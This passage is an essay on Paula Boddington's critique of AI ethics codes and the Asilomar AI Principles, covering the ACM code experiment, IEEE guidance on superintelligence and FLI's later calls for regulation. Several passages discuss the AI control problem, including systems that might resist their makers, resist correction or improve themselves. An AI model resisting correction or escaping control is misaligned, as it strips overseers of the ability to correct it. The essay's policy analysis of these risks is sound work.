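Boddington wants organisations to state clearly the limits of their control over the particular kind of AI they make. She wants lawyers, economists and social scientists to help write the codes, along with people from every level of an organisation. She would even include some people who are indifferent to technology, because they are less likely to be dazzled by it. She told Davey that medicine had benefited from citizens' groups that watched it closely and from "maverick" doctors who questioned its aims.

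She also wants organisations to protect whistleblowers, check the effects of their codes and plan for revising them. Her most original suggestion is to make somebody responsible for institutional memory. This person would keep track of the organisation's past thinking about its values, and might notice when it was about to exceed a limit it had once called fixed.

Engineers must be able to turn a code into practical steps. A promise to produce "benefit for all" will have no impact by itself. Boddington therefore admired the IEEE's work on technical standards for matters such as transparency and bias. The abstract of her later Oxford handbook chapter, *Normative modes* (Dubber, Pasquale and colleagues, 2020), says that codes are useful but have limits and dangers, while standards can be especially good for achieving technical goals. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, reports that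 critics still fault the field for giving practitioners too little guidance for their daily work. They also say that practitioners who do get tools tend to adopt them uncritically, which is close to Boddington's worry about box-ticking.

An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, cites Boddington in support of the view that codes can be morally problematic. It also reports the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that constant oversight of science is impractical and that only scientists can fully appreciate what their work might lead to. This gives some reason to doubt how much outsiders can do about the control problem, because few people outside the field could tell whether a system was likely to resist its makers. But the people best placed to judge often have the most to gain from going ahead, so Boddington's list of outsiders should also include technical experts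 who do not work for the developer.

Boddington does not claim to have solved the control problem. She sees how to write codes while it remains unsolved as a somewhat different question. This separation is reasonable, since people need rules for working with incomplete knowledge as well as research to fill the gaps. But it means her recommendations are much more about how to write and run a code than about what developers should do if they find they are losing control.

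### Do codes change what developers do?

A year after the book came out, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, many of them drawn from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest learned that its culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. In each scenario, all participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

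The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. In the university's announcement (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill calls keeping a code up to date admirable, but asks what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

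Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that knowing the story made the difference. The result still fits Boddington's view that stories can get past people's defences. She recalls the prophet Nathan, who led King David to condemn his own conduct by telling him about a rich man who stole a poor man's sheep.

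The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code does little by itself, but weaker evidence against codes in general. The groups were small enough that McNamara and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, and the comparison group had also heard about ethical standards. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, though others found no effect. Above all, the participants had no boss to resist and no penalty to fear. Boddington already believed that a code without an institution behind it achieves little, so the result is roughly what she would have predicted. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities, which suggests that they needed protection and somewhere to report more than a reminder of right and wrong.

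The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the kind of code Boddington thought might work. It covers loss of control, and although signing is voluntary, it is tied to duties in the EU's AI Act. This partly fixes the weakness in enforcement. It does much less about the gap in knowledge, because legally requiring a company to assess whether it might lose control of a model does not give it a reliable way to find out.

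Outside evaluators may help with that gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such evaluators have technical knowledge that most of Boddington's outsiders would lack, and they may find problems that the public could not. But if their access depends on a company's permission, the company can limit what they see or stop inviting them. A legal duty to give them access would make that harder.

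## What she made of the Asilomar AI Principles

Boddington comments most directly on FLI's long-term agenda near the end of her book, where she works through the Asilomar AI Principles. She has few objections to their aims, but mostly criticizes the wording for obscuring how hard the aims would be to achieve and who would have to achieve them.

### How FLI drew up the principles

In January 2017 FLI held a five-day meeting at Asilomar, where the biologists had agreed on their precautions in 1975. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the aim was to find out whether the research community shared a vision for AI and, if so, what it was. Public interest in AI was growing, and FLI thought the people developing it had a responsibility and an opportunity to shape it for the best.

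FLI's staff collected opinions from recent reports on how society should manage AI and looked for overlaps. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees and heavily revised their draft list of principles. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed everyone on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

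The result, FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has 23 principles in three groups. Five are about research, including its funding and cooperation between teams. Thirteen are about ethics and values, including safety, privacy and autonomous weapons. The last five are about longer-term issues:

- Capability caution (19): because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become.
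- Importance (20): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- Risks (21): efforts to prevent harm, especially catastrophe or extinction, must be in proportion to the expected impact.
- Recursive self-improvement (22): systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, must be under strict safety and control measures.
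- Common good (23): people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

People can accept the principle on risks without believing that disaster is likely. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million deaths. That is a reason to prepare even if disaster is unlikely, but people who disagree about the probability will disagree about how much to prepare.

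FLI published comments from researchers who had signed the principles. Roman Yampolskiy compared the capability caution principle to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and thought that people who prepared for maximally capable AI would be well placed even if they were wrong. That is true only if the preparation takes few resources. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also agreed with the principle, but it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He thought this a distraction from problems such as job loss. The wording does not imply that, since AI could have no known upper limit even if superhuman AI were a century away.

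Boddington's project had no representative at the Asilomar meeting. On the University of Oxford project's website, she says this was "for reasons beyond my control" and that she was unable to contribute to the principles. In *Some Suggestions for How to Proceed* (2017), the last chapter of her book, she adds that she was not there because invitations went to the grants' principal investigators.

She found it unclear how the participants had been selected. Many held FLI grants, and no formal process had ensured that they represented their fields. From the list of names, she estimated that about 20 per cent were women. She writes that principles drawn up by prominent people "have their place" but may miss things that less powerful people would notice. She had told Davey about research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group will probably solve a problem better than a uniform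 group with higher IQs.

She also wanted to know what the participants had seriously disagreed about. People can reach consensus by choosing words abstract enough to mask their disagreement, and a report that included minority opinions would have given people more to debate. The example of Weld and Yampolskiy supports her point, because they signed the same sentence but understood it very differently. FLI deserves some credit for publishing Weld's doubts, but its account of the meeting does not list the versions that failed to reach 90 per cent agreement.

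### Research, ethics and values

Boddington finds the research principles hard to disagree with, but notices that they leave out the public. This matters because people differ over what would count as a benefit from AI. A private company paying for research into beneficial AI might count dependence on its products as a benefit. She also wants an explanation of who will pay for such research and why cooperation and transparency are particularly difficult in AI.

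She comments in more detail on the principles about ethics and values. One is that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. She doubts that this is always technically possible, and suggests a more realistic version that promises it only "as far as possible", with steps to assign responsibility and redress when nobody can establish the cause. Strict liability already works in a similar way, since a claimant does not have to show exactly what went wrong.

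In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) accepts FLI's view that AI will profoundly alter human life, but objects that the principles require transparency only about harm and judicial decisions. He argues that many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Boddington's version has the same gap, because people don't investigate harms they haven't noticed.

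FLI's principle on responsibility makes designers "stakeholders" in the moral implications of how people use and misuse their systems. Boddington approves of the sentiment but warns that holding people responsible for problems they cannot realistically control could be counterproductive. She cites evidence that responsibility without adequate control is a major source of stress at work, with serious effects on health. Her warning does not fully apply to superintelligence, because developers remain responsible for deciding to build it.

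The principle on human control is that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to machines. Boddington points out that this could mean either that some human chooses or that everyone can. On the first reading, a few people might keep full control of their machines while everybody else lives under decisions they never agreed to. This is one of her best points, because solving the control problem would not remove that danger and might make it worse.

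She sharply criticizes the principle that AI should respect human rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, because some cultures' values conflict with some understandings of human rights. She remarks that people who spend all day fixing inconsistencies in computer programs might have noticed this. She says the principles on shared benefit and prosperity do not make clear who is responsible for the sharing, so governments may have to deal with job losses and growing inequality. She also observes that letting the enemy win is one way to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

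Value alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Boddington thinks people can do this only by examining the particular setting in which a system works. She also thinks that making the values explicit might even improve them. Her advice to examine the setting is good for a robot in a care home, but it is harder to follow for a general-purpose model, which millions of people use for tasks its makers never considered, and harder still for a superintelligence that might leave any setting its designers had in mind.

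### Her comment on superintelligence

Boddington discusses only one of the five longer-term principles, the one on the common good, in three sentences. She gives more space to the principle that powerful AI should not subvert civic life.

Boddington says the principle seems to suggest that people can align a superintelligence with widely shared ideals. That is a natural reading, and a developer confident of success could treat the principle as permission to go ahead. But FLI wrote that superintelligence should "only" be developed in the service of such ideals, which implies that nobody should build it if nobody can make it serve them. FLI had also been funding alignment research because the problem was unsolved, so she and FLI were closer on this point than her comment suggests.

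Her other objection is that much depends on how people identify "widely shared" ideals. Ideals held by a large minority are also widely shared, and a majority's ideals can do "untold damage" to a minority. For example, millions of people hold each of the opposing views on abortion, and the principle doesn't help to choose between them. FLI could reply that the second half of the principle protects minorities, since a superintelligence that harmed them would not be benefiting all humanity. Boddington doesn't consider this reply, but her doubts about what counts as a benefit would apply to it too. Her objection is strong, and it would remain even if engineers could make a superintelligence do exactly what they intended.

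Elsewhere she agrees with FLI about more than this short passage suggests. Citing FLI's interview with Kay Firth-Butterfield, one of the signatories, she says AI needs long-term and global thinking, and that present civic processes discourage such thinking. She calls technical work on safety "absolutely necessary". In her article on the rocky territory ahead, she treats the control problem as a significant difficulty for professional ethics. None of this commits her to FLI's views on capability limits or extinction.

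Unfortunately, she passed over the principles on risks and on recursive self-improvement. The principle on risks partly answers a question she raises early in the book and leaves open: how to weigh distant and uncertain dangers against immediate ones. The principle on self-improvement requires strict control of the kind of system that, according to her argument about codes, professionals might be least able to control. She was well placed to ask what such control would consist of.

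In her general comments, Boddington suggests that FLI could phrase some principles as questions, which would keep discussion open without giving up consensus. This would suit the common good principle, where the main issue is which ideals it means. It would suit the self-improvement principle less well, because a developer can answer a question however it likes.

She also says the principles should concentrate on what is distinctive about AI and avoid statements that could apply to any technology or business. The longer-term principles do rather well by that test, because hardly any other technology might redesign itself, whereas privacy and shared prosperity are issues for many industries. But she thinks the principles focus too much on AI in general, when many of the value questions are local and therefore easier. That is often true, but it is least likely to be true of questions about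 superintelligence.

### Vague principles and practical standards

In her interview with Lofthouse in February 2018, Boddington called the Asilomar principles "very vague and aspirational" and contrasted them with the more practical work of the IEEE, the engineers' organisation. She was not a neutral judge, because she sat on one of the IEEE initiative's committees and was helping with its standard for ethical system design. She had been kinder in her article a few months earlier, where she said broad principles may be a useful starting point, especially if they stress the values AI is most likely to challenge and explain why.

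The contrast describes the technical standards fairly. IEEE's *Executive Summary* lists projects on transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias and the handling of children's and employees' data, among others. An engineer could use a standard on any of these to check an existing system.

It is much less fair as a contrast between FLI and the IEEE on superintelligence. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which came out a month before the Asilomar meeting, has a section on the subject. The section's committee, led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI, urged developers to adopt Bostrom's "common good principle". This is almost word for word the principle that Boddington criticised in FLI's list, so her objections apply to both documents.

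The IEEE section contains more practical advice. The committee recommended review boards for projects to build very capable systems, with a special review triggered by agreed events such as rapid self-improvement or a system resisting correction. It wanted systems to be safe by design, with confinement only as a backup, because safety may be hard to add later. It compared this to the programming language C, whose designers chose a way of storing text that saved memory but left programs open to a common type of attack decades later. A review board would still have to decide what to do after one of the agreed events, but this advice is much closer to a procedure than anything in FLI's list.

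The first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, omits the superintelligence chapter. The editors said they had to leave it out "for timing reasons", along with chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality. They described their recommendations as both aspirational and practical, and began with broad principles of their own. The IEEE's recommendations were most practical for technology that engineers could already inspect.

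This supports the best reply to Boddington, which is that people can agree on broad aims before anyone knows enough to write detailed rules. In 2017 nobody could have written a useful test for a self-improving system without knowing how it would work. People could still agree that such a system would need strict control, and several thousand have since signed a list that includes this. The IEEE's general principles committee likewise hoped that its work would support later standards. The reply's weakness is that people can sign a broad principle without committing any money or time, so such agreement is useful mainly if somebody goes on to write the rules.

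### From principles to law

FLI itself later sought more than voluntary principles. In March 2023 it called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Silicon Valley did not heed the call (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). On 22 October 2025 FLI launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably.

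The statement meets part of Boddington's criticism. FLI no longer leaves room to assume that a safe superintelligence is possible, and it gives the public a say. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that in a poll FLI released at the same time, 64 per cent of American respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But "strong public buy-in" is hardly more precise than "widely shared ideals", and a majority could still approve something that harms a minority. Boddington's 2017 view that regulation should not be about "banning" things is also hard to reconcile with a prohibition, although Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as simply a demand for adequate safety measures.

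In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Tegmark praised the refusal in FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), but did not think people's safety and rights should depend on what a company chose to allow. He wanted lawmakers to put the limits into law.

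FLI's AI Safety Index grades companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports FLI's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. FLI campaigns for regulation, so it is not a neutral judge, but the finding fits Boddington's view that a code needs an institution behind it. Legislators may not create one soon. According to FLI's newsletter *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the Trump administration was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would only have required large developers to publish safety plans.
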